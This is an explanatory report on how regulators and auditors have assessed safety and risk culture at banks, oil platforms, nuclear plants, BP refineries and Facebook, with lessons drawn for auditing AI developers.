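By 2015 the team had carried out more than 50 assessments at banks, insurers, pension funds and trust offices. It found serious problems on more than half of the boards it assessed, and some of its work led to the dismissal of directors. An independent consultancy asked directors at nine institutions, outside experts and government officials about the programme, and most were positive, praising the supervisors' professionalism and method. Their praise doesn't show whether the institutions became safer.

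Conley and colleagues interviewed 25 supervisors, bankers and advisers, and concluded that the programme's tangible effect was unproven. They had not set out to measure that effect, and their sample consisted of whoever agreed to talk. Interviewees described both successes and failures. One director reacted angrily to the assessors' report, but two years later the institution had made the proposed changes. At another institution, the assessors returned to find little change and lasting resentment.

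Bankers also disagreed about whether a board can hide its usual behaviour from observers. Some thought directors forget the observers within minutes, and one said the assessors had told him that a truly domineering chief executive could behave for only half an hour. But one chief executive said his directors acted so strangely in front of the observers that he asked them what was going on. His board had settled its disagreements before the observed meeting because he feared the observers would mistake argument for dysfunction. The observers were hoping to see argument, so this may have made a healthy board look worse.

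Some of the assessments' influence may also come from the central bank's separate power to test whether directors are "fit and proper" for their posts. People who fail cannot take up the post. The bank's staff told Conley and colleagues that these tests were not directly connected to the culture assessments. Many bankers believed that they were, and a lawyer who advised boards thought that much less would have changed without the threat of failing them. An outside auditor who used the same interviews and observations could not make this threat. Some bankers objected to the threat on principle, since no law forbids a dominant chief executive and nobody had voted for the central bank's idea of a good board.

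*Moving from reflex to reflection* (De Nederlandsche Bank, 2023) reviews the results of the central bank's own examinations of 19 Dutch and foreign banks since 2015. Boards had improved how they made decisions and were paying more systematic attention to behaviour. At banks examined more than once, directors reflected more on their habits and deliberately tried to change them. But at half of the banks, top executives still didn't reflect often enough on what they were doing, and almost a third had trouble handling disagreement at the top.

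The supervisors were judging their own programme, without a comparison group. They had mostly chosen banks that already worried them, and some of those would probably have improved anyway. They also mention rising public expectations as a cause of change, and concede that pressure from supervisors can encourage the hasty fixes they criticise.

Their most useful result for an auditor is that about half of the banks overrated their own risk culture, which is the banking term for safety culture. At one bank, senior managers thought they were "invincible" at managing risk and saw little to improve. Another had put risk management high on its agenda, but top managers celebrated only commercial successes and took no notice when someone blocked a deal because it was too risky. Employees concluded that commercial success mattered more, whereas an auditor who read the agenda would have concluded that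 risk management was a priority.

Bankers who spoke to Conley and colleagues also complained that assessors spent too much time on boards and too little on middle managers, who in one banker's view really change a culture. The assessors have sometimes looked at trading teams and control departments too. An assessment confined to an AI developer's board could easily miss that engineers had stopped reporting odd test results.

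### Complacency at Commonwealth Bank

In August 2017 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, ordered an inquiry into Commonwealth Bank, the largest of them. The government's financial intelligence agency was suing the bank for breaching anti-money-laundering laws. The bank had also charged for financial advice it never gave, and its insurance business had relied on an outdated definition of a heart attack.

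APRA appointed a panel of three: John Laker, its own former chair; Jillian Broadbent, a former banker and company director; and Graeme Samuel, a former head of the competition regulator. They had little more than six months, with a team from APRA and the consultancy Oliver Wyman. Laker, Broadbent and Samuel (2018), in *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia*, set out what they did:

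- The panel interviewed 15 current and former directors and top executives, and the team interviewed more than 75 senior employees.
- The team held 11 further interviews with members of the executive committee about how its members behaved together, and 11 focus groups with about 110 managers chosen at random.
- It sent a survey of 61 questions to nearly 10,000 staff in the bank's top five layers, and about 6,000 replied.
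- It reviewed more than 10,000 documents and several recent incidents.

The panel concluded that years of financial success had "dulled the senses" of the institution. Executives blamed poor results on changing social expectations, regulators and the media, and told interviewers that they had done their best. Staff said that the bank was big and complicated. People completed their part of a process without taking responsibility for the outcome. Managers rarely lost pay when risks went wrong. They also thought of the bank as naturally cautious because of how it handled financial risks, which made them less alert to the danger of breaking the law or mistreating customers.

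Some apparent signs of a good culture were part of the problem. Executives had made the once combative bank friendlier, but colleagues who trusted each other's good intentions then challenged each other less. The bank had the industry's best customer satisfaction scores, but customer complaints often carried little weight in its decisions.

An assessor who asked only whether staff felt safe speaking up would have given the bank a good mark, but the panel found that it was poor at fixing the problems they raised. In 2014 the bank started a campaign called SpeakUP, which seems to have worked. Staff told the inquiry that they could raise problems without being blamed, and they logged more and more of them in a central system. Managers then postponed the deadlines for fixing these problems, or marked them as resolved and had to reopen them later. Relatively few survey respondents agreed that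 people at the bank dealt well with issues before they became major.

Inquiries of this size can still leave large gaps. About 4,000 people didn't answer the survey. If 70% of those who replied had agreed with a statement, the share among everyone who received the survey could be anywhere from 42% (if all the others disagreed) to 82% (if they all agreed). The panel partly dealt with this by comparing the survey with interviews, documents and randomly chosen focus groups, and relying on patterns that appeared in several of them.

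Hindsight is a harder problem, as it was for the investigators at Stafford. APRA later asked other large financial institutions to assess themselves against the report, and many recognised similar weaknesses. In New Zealand, where Australian companies own the biggest banks, regulators reviewed culture and conduct in 2018 without a comparable scandal to explain. A contributor to Starling Insights reports that the regulators found significant weaknesses in how firms managed the risk of misconduct, but no egregious misconduct. Complacency may well have contributed to what happened at Commonwealth Bank, but if it is this common, an assessor who finds it at a bank can't conclude that a scandal is coming.

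The panel also had an awkward connection with the regulator, because the panel concentrated on the previous five years and Laker was still running APRA when that period began. The panel's terms of reference covered the bank's failings but not whether APRA should have noticed them.

### The penalty and the repairs

APRA added A$1 billion to the bank's minimum capital requirement, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank's Success 'Dulled Senses,' APRA Inquiry Finds* (2018). A bank with a higher requirement has to fund more of its business with shareholders' money, which usually costs more than deposits or borrowing. Shareholders therefore had a reason to care about a culture that had until then been very profitable for them. APRA (2018) also announced that it had accepted an enforceable undertaking, a formal promise that a regulator can enforce in court. The bank said in a statement carried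 by interest.co.nz that it would implement all 35 of the panel's recommendations.

The panel had reason to doubt such promises. The bank had been trying since 2010 to divide responsibility for risk more clearly, and was still not done. It had repeatedly closed problems with its money-laundering controls, then needed new programmes to address them. When the panel asked for detailed plans and budgets for current programmes, the bank often failed to provide them.

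This time an independent reviewer, the consultancy Promontory, checked the bank's progress and reported on it regularly. APRA halved the extra capital requirement in 2020 and removed the rest in 2022, after the bank had completed its plan. Dutch supervisors attached no such financial consequence to their colours, and nobody checked whether Stafford Hospital's trust acted on its early critics' advice. A reviewer can confirm that a bank has created a committee or rewritten its pay policy much more easily than that its executives have become less complacent. The executives may have become more careful because they were under review, so a better test would be how they behave after several profitable years without one.

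### What a survey can compare

An inquiry like the one into Commonwealth Bank is too expensive to repeat at every bank. APRA therefore developed an online survey for staff at many firms, to compare each firm's answers with a benchmark. According to a contributor to Starling Insights, APRA piloted the survey at a few firms and planned to extend it. APRA also carried out a smaller number of detailed reviews each year. In these, specialists combined surveys with interviews, focus groups and documents, then tracked what the firm did about their findings.

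A comparison of this kind makes sense only if people who work together give similar answers, because otherwise the average may not describe any actual workplace. Elizabeth Sheedy and Barbara Griffin, researchers at Macquarie University, tested this by surveying bank staff in Australia and Canada. They found that colleagues in the same business unit tended to agree on how seriously people there took risk. Units within one bank could differ considerably, so a single score for the whole bank would hide those differences.

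Researchers usually measure such agreement with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between units / (variance between units + variance within units)

An ICC of 0 means that colleagues resemble each other no more than they resemble people elsewhere in the bank. An ICC of 1 means that everyone in a unit gives the same answer. Even a low value can support a comparison if enough people reply, because their individual quirks partly cancel out. For a unit with *n* respondents, the reliability of the average is:

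reliability = *n* × ICC / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ICC)

Suppose the ICC is 0.1, so that nine-tenths of the variation is between colleagues in the same unit. An average from 30 people would have a reliability of about 0.77, compared with 0.36 for an average from five. The survey could therefore rank large branches fairly well but would assess a small specialist team poorly. Many of the teams that matter most at an AI developer, such as the group that tests a model for dangerous abilities, may be small.

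Survey averages can be reliable and still misrepresent the danger. Staff at Commonwealth Bank believed that their bank was conservative, and a survey of that belief would have found strong agreement. Sheedy and Griffin also found that senior staff had a more favourable view than junior staff, so a bank that surveys mainly executives will probably get a flattering result. This fits the Dutch finding that half of the banks overrated themselves.

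Sheedy and Griffin found that staff who saw a stronger risk culture around them also reported better conduct, such as speaking up about problems, and less manipulation of controls. This is encouraging, but the same people described both the culture and the conduct. Someone who likes their employer may rate both generously, and someone who manipulates controls may not admit it. A stronger test would compare survey scores with records that the respondents didn't produce, such as later fines or audit failures.

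### Culture on paper

Michael Power's theory that organisations make themselves auditable applies to culture too. In a 2013 report on risk culture in financial organisations, Power, Simon Ashby and Tommaso Palermo found that firms had turned their risk culture into documents, partly to satisfy regulators. An auditor can read these documents, but a firm can write a statement of its risk culture without changing who wins an argument between a trader and a risk manager.

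The Dutch supervisors tried to avoid this problem. They abandoned an early attempt to score culture with a metric, and they refuse to tell boards what a correct culture looks like. Some of the bankers they supervised still felt they were facing a checklist. One complained to Conley and colleagues that he could be thoroughly unpleasant and still count as a very good bank manager, as long as he filed every form completely and on time.

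Part of the pressure on bank examiners comes from the people who review their work. According to a contributor to Starling Insights, these reviewers test whether examiners followed procedure, so examiners who expect blame after a failure resort to ticking boxes. An examiner who relies on her own judgement and gets it wrong lacks the protection of having followed procedure. Steven Maijoor, who chairs supervision at the Dutch central bank, is wary of concentrating too much on culture. He argues in Starling Insights that behaviour is what ultimately matters, and that governance affects it.

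At the end of 2015, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, dropped a planned review of culture in banks. It decided that the firms differed too much for a useful comparison and that it would be better to deal with each one individually. Some politicians suspected that the government had pressured the FCA to drop the review, which the FCA denied. The differences between firms are a good argument against ranking banks by culture, but they don't rule out assessing one bank at a time, as the Dutch do.

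### Holding named managers responsible

Culture is also difficult to prove in court. Since 2001, Australian criminal law has let prosecutors establish a company's guilt partly by showing that its culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. A contributor to Starling Insights said in 2025 that no prosecutor had used the provision.

British regulators instead hold individuals responsible. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016, regulators must approve appointments to the most important posts. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of these so that every important area has someone in charge. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager responsible for that area, but they must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally wanted managers to prove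 that they had taken such steps, but that version never took effect. Banks must also certify each year that other staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs.

The regime addresses a weakness that the panel found at Commonwealth Bank, where it was unclear who at the top was responsible for important risks. Australia introduced a similar regime in 2018. An auditor can test much of such a regime without interpreting anyone's attitudes, by choosing a risk and asking who is responsible for it. If two executives each name the other, the company will struggle to dispute the finding.

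The evidence that the British regime improves conduct is mostly opinion. When the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety of British banks, evaluated the regime in 2020, nearly all the firms surveyed said it had a positive effect on individual behaviour, but they were answering their own regulator about rules it enforces. Regulators have penalised few people under the regime. They fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, in 2018 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, and a former chief information officer of TSB in 2023 over a disastrous move to a new computer system. There may be so few cases because managers have become more careful, or because regulators find it hard to prove what reasonable steps would have been.

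Managers who might have to defend themselves later also have a reason to document every decision, which can add to the paperwork Power and his colleagues described. Being named on a map doesn't guarantee that a person has authority, as in the invented case of the reassigned safety lead.

### What internal auditors now have to test

Most large banks also have internal auditors, who check the bank's controls for its board. In December 2025 the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international standard-setter, issued a requirement on organisational behaviour that takes effect a year later. Auditors who follow the institute's standards must apply it when they give assurance on organisational behaviour. It covers how an organisation governs behaviour and how it manages and controls the resulting risks. It doesn't require internal audit teams to examine behaviour every year or to certify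 that a culture is good. An organisation could therefore pass such an audit while bad behaviour continues, as Wells Fargo did with its EthicsLine.

Auditors can go further if their employer lets them. *Leeds Building Society*, a case study by the UK's audit regulator, the FRC, describes an internal audit of culture at a British mortgage lender. The auditors divided their tests into three groups: processes, incentives such as pay and recruitment, and what employees believed and did. They tested the first two mostly with ordinary audit methods. For the third, they had to talk to a representative sample of staff in individual interviews and focus groups.

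Internal auditors know the organisation and can return after a few months, which makes such conversations easier for them than for a visitor. But they report to the board and depend on the organisation for their careers. They are therefore poorly placed to conclude that the problem lies with the board, which was the Dutch supervisors' most common finding.

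## Oil, refining and nuclear plants that measured safety culture

Surveys of bank staff usually rely on the same people to describe both the culture and the conduct. Oil platforms and nuclear plants keep records of leaks, emergency shutdowns and faulty equipment, so researchers there can compare what staff think of the culture with what happened. A survey on a Norwegian oil platform gave a favourable picture of the culture the year before a gas blowout nearly destroyed the platform. However, American nuclear plants whose staff rated the culture lower tended to have more operating problems.

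### The blowout on Snorre Alpha

On 28 November 2004, a crew on Snorre Alpha, a North Sea platform run by the Norwegian company Statoil, was pulling pipe out of a damaged well to prepare the well for reuse. The pipe acted like a piston and sucked gas up from the reservoir. The gas escaped through worn casing and rose from the seabed beneath the platform. Lindberg's *Blowout on Snorre A* reports that the gas reached 60% of the concentration at which a spark could have set it alight. Helicopters took most of the 216 people to safety. Thirty-five stayed behind, mixed heavy mud through the night and pumped it down the well, which stopped the flow the next morning.

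Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority investigated the Snorre A gas leak and concluded that only chance and favourable circumstances had prevented a major accident. It listed 28 breaches of the regulations, the earliest more than a year old. People had ignored the company's governing documents and misunderstood risk assessments, and managers had not been involved enough. Statoil's internal inquiry also blamed poor planning, poor understanding of the risk and failure to follow the documents, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Human error cited for Snorre A gas leak*.

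Staff on the platform had answered a safety culture survey in 2003. In *Assessing safety culture* and a 2009 article that asked whether such assessment was "a mission impossible", Antonsen compared the survey results with two investigations of the blowout. The survey was favourable, but the investigators found serious weaknesses in some of the same areas. Antonsen trusted the investigators more, because they had looked harder and the company badly needed to know what had gone wrong. He thought a questionnaire mostly records the attitudes people are willing to state. The investigators had reconstructed what people did on one job.

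Another possible explanation is that the platform's crew described their own habits accurately but knew little about the planners' habits. Of the 28 breaches, 21 happened on land while the work was being planned, and only seven happened on the platform.

According to World Oil (2008), Statoil had also taken over the platform only in 2003, and had not required an independent review of its technical condition. The crew's conduct on the night doesn't suggest a uniformly poor culture. The platform's manager restarted the generators to power the mud pumps, although this risked igniting the gas. Some people on land criticised him for not evacuating everyone, but the regulator praised those who stayed for preventing something worse.

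### How much one accident can prove

Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, repeated Antonsen's comparison at a Dutch air force squadron. In September 2013, 31 of its 76 members filled in a survey. For each of 28 topics, they chose one of five descriptions of working life, which the researchers had ranked from "pathological" to "generative". A few weeks later, one of the squadron's helicopters struck a light post with its rotor while taxiing. The crew had refused a parking spot they thought was unsafe and were on the way to one they had chosen themselves. The researchers compared the survey with the official investigation and concluded that features that had scored as mature in the survey, such as the crew's freedom to use their own judgement, had caused the accident.

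This shows how the same discretion can prevent one accident and contribute to another, but it is weak evidence that scores predict accidents. The researchers decided which maturity level matched each of the investigators' findings. They classed the co-pilot's annoyance with an irritable ground marshaller as "pathological", although anyone can get annoyed occasionally.

Even a useful survey will often give good scores to places that later have accidents. Suppose 80 of 100 platforms score well and have a 1% yearly chance of a blowout, while the other 20 score badly and have a 3% chance. We would expect 0.8 blowouts a year on the good platforms and 0.6 on the bad ones. More than half the blowouts would happen on platforms with good scores, even though a bad score triples the risk. Antonsen's case is stronger evidence against a survey than a good score followed by an accident, because the survey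 results contradicted the investigators' findings about specific practices. But it covers only one platform, which he studied because something had gone wrong there.

Studies of more platforms give mixed results. Kvalheim, Antonsen and Haugen (2016), in *Safety climate as an indicator for major accident risk*, checked whether surveys could have given warning of three serious close calls offshore. Only one of the three installations had scored below the industry average the year before, and scores changed so little between surveys that managers might well have ignored the changes. *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks*, a study of 2,188 respondents and 28 installations at one company, found that worse scores went with more oil and gas leaks over the next 12 months. The scores explained more of the variation in leaks than technical indicators did. However, worse scores also went with more leaks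 in the 12 months before the survey, so staff may partly have been reporting problems they had already seen.

A survey that predicts poorly can still be a useful reason to ask further questions. In 2017 a survey of offshore workers by the Norwegian regulator now called Havtil showed safety culture getting worse, while the regulator's indicators of major accident risk were improving. According to Havtil's *RNNP*, the regulator responded by sending researchers to interview workers, and more of them were worried that recent changes had unintentionally increased the risks.

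### Sixty-three nuclear plants

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) describes the largest test, which used a survey from the summer of 2010 covering 63 American nuclear power sites, or 97% of those operating in the country. Of the 6,333 randomly chosen workers invited, 2,876 gave usable replies. The researchers compared each site's average answers with records kept by the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and by the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

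A correlation of −1 would mean that every rise in the culture score went with a proportionate fall in problems, and 0 would mean that there was no linear relation. The main results were as follows, with an asterisk where the correlation was statistically significant at the 5% level:

| Problem | Correlation with culture score, 2010 | Correlation with culture score, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
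| Allegations from site workers to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings linked to culture-related causes | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Extra oversight by the regulator | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Power lost through unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Workplace accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

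All but one of these correlations have the expected sign. In the full study, 13 of the 22 correlations with the overall score were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. But the correlations are modest. The correlation of −0.37 means that the culture score accounts for about 14% of the variation in unplanned shutdowns in 2010. With only 63 sites, the true correlation with the next year's shutdowns could be from about −0.02 to −0.49. A plant's score would therefore be a poor predictor of that plant's future performance.

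Lasting problems at some plants could explain the 2011 column more simply than an effect of culture on later safety. A plant with old pumps and a demoralised workforce could score badly on the 2010 survey and have too many shutdowns in both years. The researchers did not adjust the 2011 results for each plant's 2010 performance, so they could not tell whether the survey added any information to the plant's existing record. They also surveyed workers only once, halfway through 2010, when many of that year's problems had already happened. They acknowledged that their data could not show cause and effect.

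Surveying the plants every year would help show whether scores fall before problems increase. If they regularly did, and the reverse did not happen, the survey would look more like an early warning. Even then, another cause, such as a budget cut, could be behind both.

In the study, nearly everyone agreed that raising safety concerns was their own responsibility. Questions of this kind averaged 6.54 out of 7, and the answers revealed little about how the plant performed. Questions about whether people at the plant promptly noticed and reported problems were much more informative. The researchers think people rate their own attitudes more generously than their colleagues'. An auditor will therefore probably learn little from asking engineers whether they personally care about safety.

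The survey was also better at describing whole plants than individuals. The published statistics imply that only about 6% of the variation in answers lay between plants. With an average of 46 respondents per plant, the formula used for the bank branches gives a reliability of about 0.73, just enough for a rough comparison. Smaller groups are harder to compare. At one nuclear plant, *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power* found that a specialised safety culture scale did not distinguish between groups of staff that ought to have differed.

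Workplace accidents were the only measure not significantly related to the overall score in either year. A plant can be good at preventing falls and cut fingers but badly prepared for a reactor accident, because the two involve different people and precautions. BP discovered a similar problem at one of its refineries.

### What inspectors look for after Davis-Besse

The NRC began to treat culture more systematically after a near disaster at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining was holding in the high-pressure cooling water. The acid had been leaking for years, and the NRC had considered the plant a good performer.

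In late 2001 the NRC prepared to order the Davis-Besse plant to shut down for an inspection, but it agreed to let the owner wait until February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced this decision, but the agency's chairman disputed that conclusion. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) names Davis-Besse as a plant with a "chilled" work environment, where managers ignored or retaliated against workers who raised concerns. If both accounts are right, the workers' fear of speaking up was only part of the problem, because the regulator also delayed acting on a danger it already suspected.

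In 2006 the NRC revised its inspections to take more account of safety culture. Inspectors start with a specific failing, such as maintenance done without an approved work order, and tag the finding with its main cause, which in this example might be the plant's poor control of its work. At the time of Morrow and colleagues' study, four findings with the same tag within 12 months counted as a theme, and the NRC then considered whether the plant was dealing with it adequately. If a plant's performance declines far enough, the NRC expects its owner to commission an outside assessment of the plant's safety culture, and NRC inspectors carry out their own, using interviews and focus groups.

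This approach gives an auditor firmer evidence than a general question about attitudes, since she can show the plant's managers the missing work order. The tags also agreed moderately with staff survey answers from the same year, and the two kinds of evidence are partly independent. But the method depends on inspectors finding something wrong, and workers who keep quiet about their concerns leave little for inspectors to find. At the end of both 2010 and 2011, no plant had a formal issue in the category for whether workers felt free to raise concerns. Yet in 2010, workers at one site made 66 allegations to the regulator, when the average was about six. An allegation may be mistaken or about something else, but 66 is a good reason to ask workers at that site whether they feel free to raise concerns.

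The regulator also has limited power over culture itself. In 2011 it published a policy statement on what a positive safety culture looks like, but Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, complained that the statement praised such cultures without requiring plant owners to have one. Norway has made a sound culture a legal duty for oil companies since 2001, but Antonsen, Nilsen and Almklov (2017), in *Regulating the intangible*, concede that such a requirement doesn't suit command-and-control regulation. They think it has still helped by getting the Norwegian regulator and the companies to pay attention to informal practices they used to overlook.

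### Peer review that the public can't read

American nuclear plants have a second group of reviewers, from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which plant operators founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO reviews each plant about every two years. Its teams include staff on loan from other plants, who watch people at work, interview them and discuss problems with managers. INPO rates the plant and gives its report to the company but does not publish it. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others at a private annual meeting.

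The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied INPO for his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), explains that the companies accept this because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Each company therefore has an interest in how the others behave. An operator also has less reason to hide a problem from a visiting colleague who has run a similar control room and can't fine anyone. A poor rating still hurts a company, because other chief executives hear about it and insurers take it into account.

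Candid reviews did not always lead to action. INPO had been criticising the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC shut it down in 1987, after operators were found to have been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's directors to deal with its culture, and senior executives left. The peer reviewers had recognised the trouble early, but they got results only after a regulator with legal powers stepped in. At Davis-Besse, neither INPO's visits nor the NRC's inspections caught the corrosion in time.

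The confidentiality that encourages this candour also means that the public has to take INPO's word. People who live near a plant can't find out its rating, and outside researchers can't check whether two INPO teams would agree or whether low-rated plants have more trouble later. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily and in confidence. INPO also owns the survey data that Morrow and colleagues used. Two of the three researchers worked for the NRC and the third for INPO, and they published no plant's score. Their study shows that the industry can release combined results without exposing individual plants, and it would be reasonable to expect combined results from peer reviews too. Publishing individual ratings is harder to justify, because managers who expect publication may start preparing for the reviewers as hospitals do for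 inspectors.

### BP's refineries before and after Texas City

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. Two months earlier, a consultancy called Telos had given managers a report on the refinery's culture, based on a survey and interviews with workers. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, the consultants had never seen a site where so many hourly workers felt they might die on any given day. Unlike at Snorre Alpha, an outside assessment described the danger clearly before the accident, so hindsight could not have influenced it, but the managers did not fix the problems in time.

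The Chemical Safety Board urged BP to commission an independent review of safety culture at its five American refineries. BP appointed an 11-member panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, and the panel reported in January 2007. It visited the refineries, held public meetings, interviewed hundreds of people and surveyed thousands of employees and contractors. It also hired technical experts to examine each refinery's process safety, meaning how it managed the risk of fires, explosions and toxic leaks.

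The panel found that BP had confused process safety with the prevention of ordinary injuries. Executives had taken falling injury rates as a sign that the refineries were safe in general. BP's auditors had added to this confidence by checking mainly whether the refineries complied with the law and had the required management systems, and doing little to find out whether those systems worked. The same problems came up in successive audits because managers had not properly fixed them.

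The panel members all knew about the Texas City explosion, so they probably expected to find a poor culture. They had some protection against this bias, because the other four refineries had not just had a disaster and the panel's job was not to explain the explosion. Its diagnosis also varied by site. Workers at Cherry Point, in Washington State, described a much more open and trusting workplace than workers at Texas City did.

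The panel recommended that an independent monitor report to BP's board on the company's progress for at least five years, and BP appointed one. This is more follow-up than most outside assessors get, but the monitor covered only the American refineries. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded while working on a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. The disaster shows the risk of a narrow scope when the same executives control work the assessors weren't asked to examine, though it doesn't prove that the panel was wrong about the refineries or that its recommendations failed there.

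### What safety audits correct

For *Audit masquerade* (2024), Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Drew Rae studied a company's reports from ordinary safety audits, which attract far less attention than a panel like Baker's. They sorted the corrective actions by what each would change. Most concerned paperwork, such as a missing signature or an out-of-date form, and few dealt directly with something that could injure a worker. The company could complete nearly all of the actions, and truthfully report this to its board, without making the work any less dangerous.

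A missing document can matter. At Snorre Alpha, ignoring the governing documents was part of what went wrong, and a form may be the only way for a night shift to learn that a valve is out of service. What auditors recommend also depends on what they are allowed to look at, and the study can't show how many serious hazards they missed. But the method takes little effort, and almost anyone could copy it. A reader of an audit of an AI developer could ask what each recommendation would change about the models, the tests or the decisions to release them.

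*How audits fail according to accident investigations* (2024), by the same researchers, examines what investigators say about audits after a disaster. Investigators typically complain that auditors checked documents without checking the work, or that managers didn't act on the findings. These complaints assume that if the auditors had looked properly, they would have found the fault and somebody would have fixed it. Once everyone knows where the fault was, it is plausible that the auditors would have found it. But Texas City gives reason to doubt that somebody would have fixed it, since managers there already had the consultants' warning.

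Investigators also rarely look at audits of similar plants that had no accident. Auditors may have checked documents the same way there, and if so, this habit can't explain why only some plants had accidents. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015), a study of the Norwegian oil industry, warns that investigators who blame an accident on poor culture may stop looking for causes too early, and may encourage companies simply to enforce their rules more strictly. Investigators of incidents at AI developers could make the same mistake.

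A fairer test would judge auditors by what they wrote before anyone knew the outcome. A regulator could collect audit reports from every plant and ask readers who don't know what happened next to rate how worried each report should have made the managers. It could then compare the ratings with leaks and shutdowns in the following years. Morrow and colleagues were able to do something similar with survey scores because the nuclear industry had kept the same records at nearly every plant in the country.

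## Facebook and other large platforms audited against open-ended duties

Facebook's privacy assessments allow a rough version of that test. The accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) completed three of them before the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018, and each time concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working.

The assessments came from a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving its users, for example by making friend lists public that some users had marked as private. A 2012 order required Facebook to run a "comprehensive privacy program" that was "reasonably designed" to address privacy risks, and to have an outside professional assess it every two years for 20 years. FTC officials told reporters that auditors would make sure the company kept its promises,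 but the order didn't explain what would make a design reasonable.

### Nine assertions and 61 controls

Facebook's managers turned this duty into statements that PwC could test. Facebook (2015) told the FTC in a letter that nine assertions defined its privacy programme and 61 controls supported them. An assertion is a claim that managers make about the programme, such as that the company assesses privacy risks, and a control is a procedure meant to make the claim true. PwC's *Report of Independent Accountants* (2018), which covers the two years to February 2017, therefore gives an opinion on "Management's Assertion", judged by "Company-specific criteria".

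Auditors call this kind of work an attestation, and their professional standards allow it. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018), Megan Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, considers attestations poorly suited to privacy. She borrows a security expert's comparison of the company to a high jumper who builds her own bar, chooses its height and then has an official certify that she cleared it.

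Gray's best example is Google, which was under a similar FTC order. Its assessor checked seven points, including whether Google had a written privacy programme, employees working on it and a process for assessing risk. The assessor confirmed, among other things, that Google had published a privacy policy and trained some of its staff. Auditors count asking an employee about a control as one kind of test, so a control described as "tested" in such a report may have been checked only that way.

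Gray wrote that attestation with sufficiently detailed criteria would look very much like an audit. She wanted assessors to trace where users' data went, find out whether users had understood what they agreed to, and discuss known breaches of the order. The accountants' professional body had already published detailed privacy principles, but companies didn't have to use them. Gray worked from public copies of the assessments with long passages blacked out, so the assessors may have done some of what she thought they had omitted.

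The scope was also narrow, because PwC left out companies that Facebook had bought but still ran independently. In 2015 the FTC asked for PwC to verify in detail how its assessment had covered acquisitions. PwC addressed its reply to Facebook, which it called "our client", and Facebook forwarded it to the FTC. EPIC, a privacy group that sued the FTC to obtain these documents, found that the agency accepted such assurances in 2015 and 2017 without further questions.

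### What happened while PwC was assessing

Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, offered Facebook users a personality quiz through an app that also collected information about their friends. About 270,000 people took part, and Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, obtained data on up to 87 million people this way. According to EPIC, the collection took place between 2014 and 2016. According to MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 audit said Facebook’s data practices were A-OK*, Facebook found out in late 2015, during the period that PwC's 2017 assessment covered.

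That assessment still concluded that the controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance of protecting users' information. It is unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about the transfer, the most relevant event of the period. PwC either relied on a client that withheld this information or knew about the transfer and decided that it didn't change its opinion.

One control helps explain how the opinion could be accurate but misleading. PwC recorded that Facebook required outside developers to agree to its policies before accessing certain data. Kogan broke those policies when he passed the data on. An assessor could correctly confirm that developers had to agree to the policies without learning whether they followed them or what Facebook did if they didn't.

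*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (Chopra, 2019) cites internal documents, described in the FTC's complaint, indicating that Facebook let apps collect excessive data if their developers spent more than a certain amount on advertising, and cut off apps whose developers spent less. Facebook settled the complaint without admitting or denying these allegations, and Chopra, an FTC commissioner, was arguing for a tougher settlement. If the allegations are right, the written rule was the same for everyone, and Facebook used its discretion in choosing whom to punish. An assessor could have discovered this by comparing how Facebook treated a sample of rule-breaking developers with how much each spent on advertising, but she would first have needed a reason to make that comparison.

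In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had failed to maintain a privacy programme reasonably designed to address the risks, although PwC had repeatedly approved the programme. By then the FTC had the advantage of knowing about Cambridge Analytica. The firm's opinions were weak evidence about privacy, but the FTC had received PwC's reports all along and, under the 2012 order, could have demanded documents from Facebook and done its own checking.

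### A more independent assessor

Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new order, which a court approved in April 2020. The FTC (2019) announced that the assessor would now have to gather, sample and test evidence independently, and could not rely primarily on managers' assertions. Facebook must also give the assessor all relevant information, according to an FTC fact sheet. Only the FTC and a committee of independent directors can approve or remove the assessor. The assessor meets that committee every quarter without managers present and also reports to the FTC.

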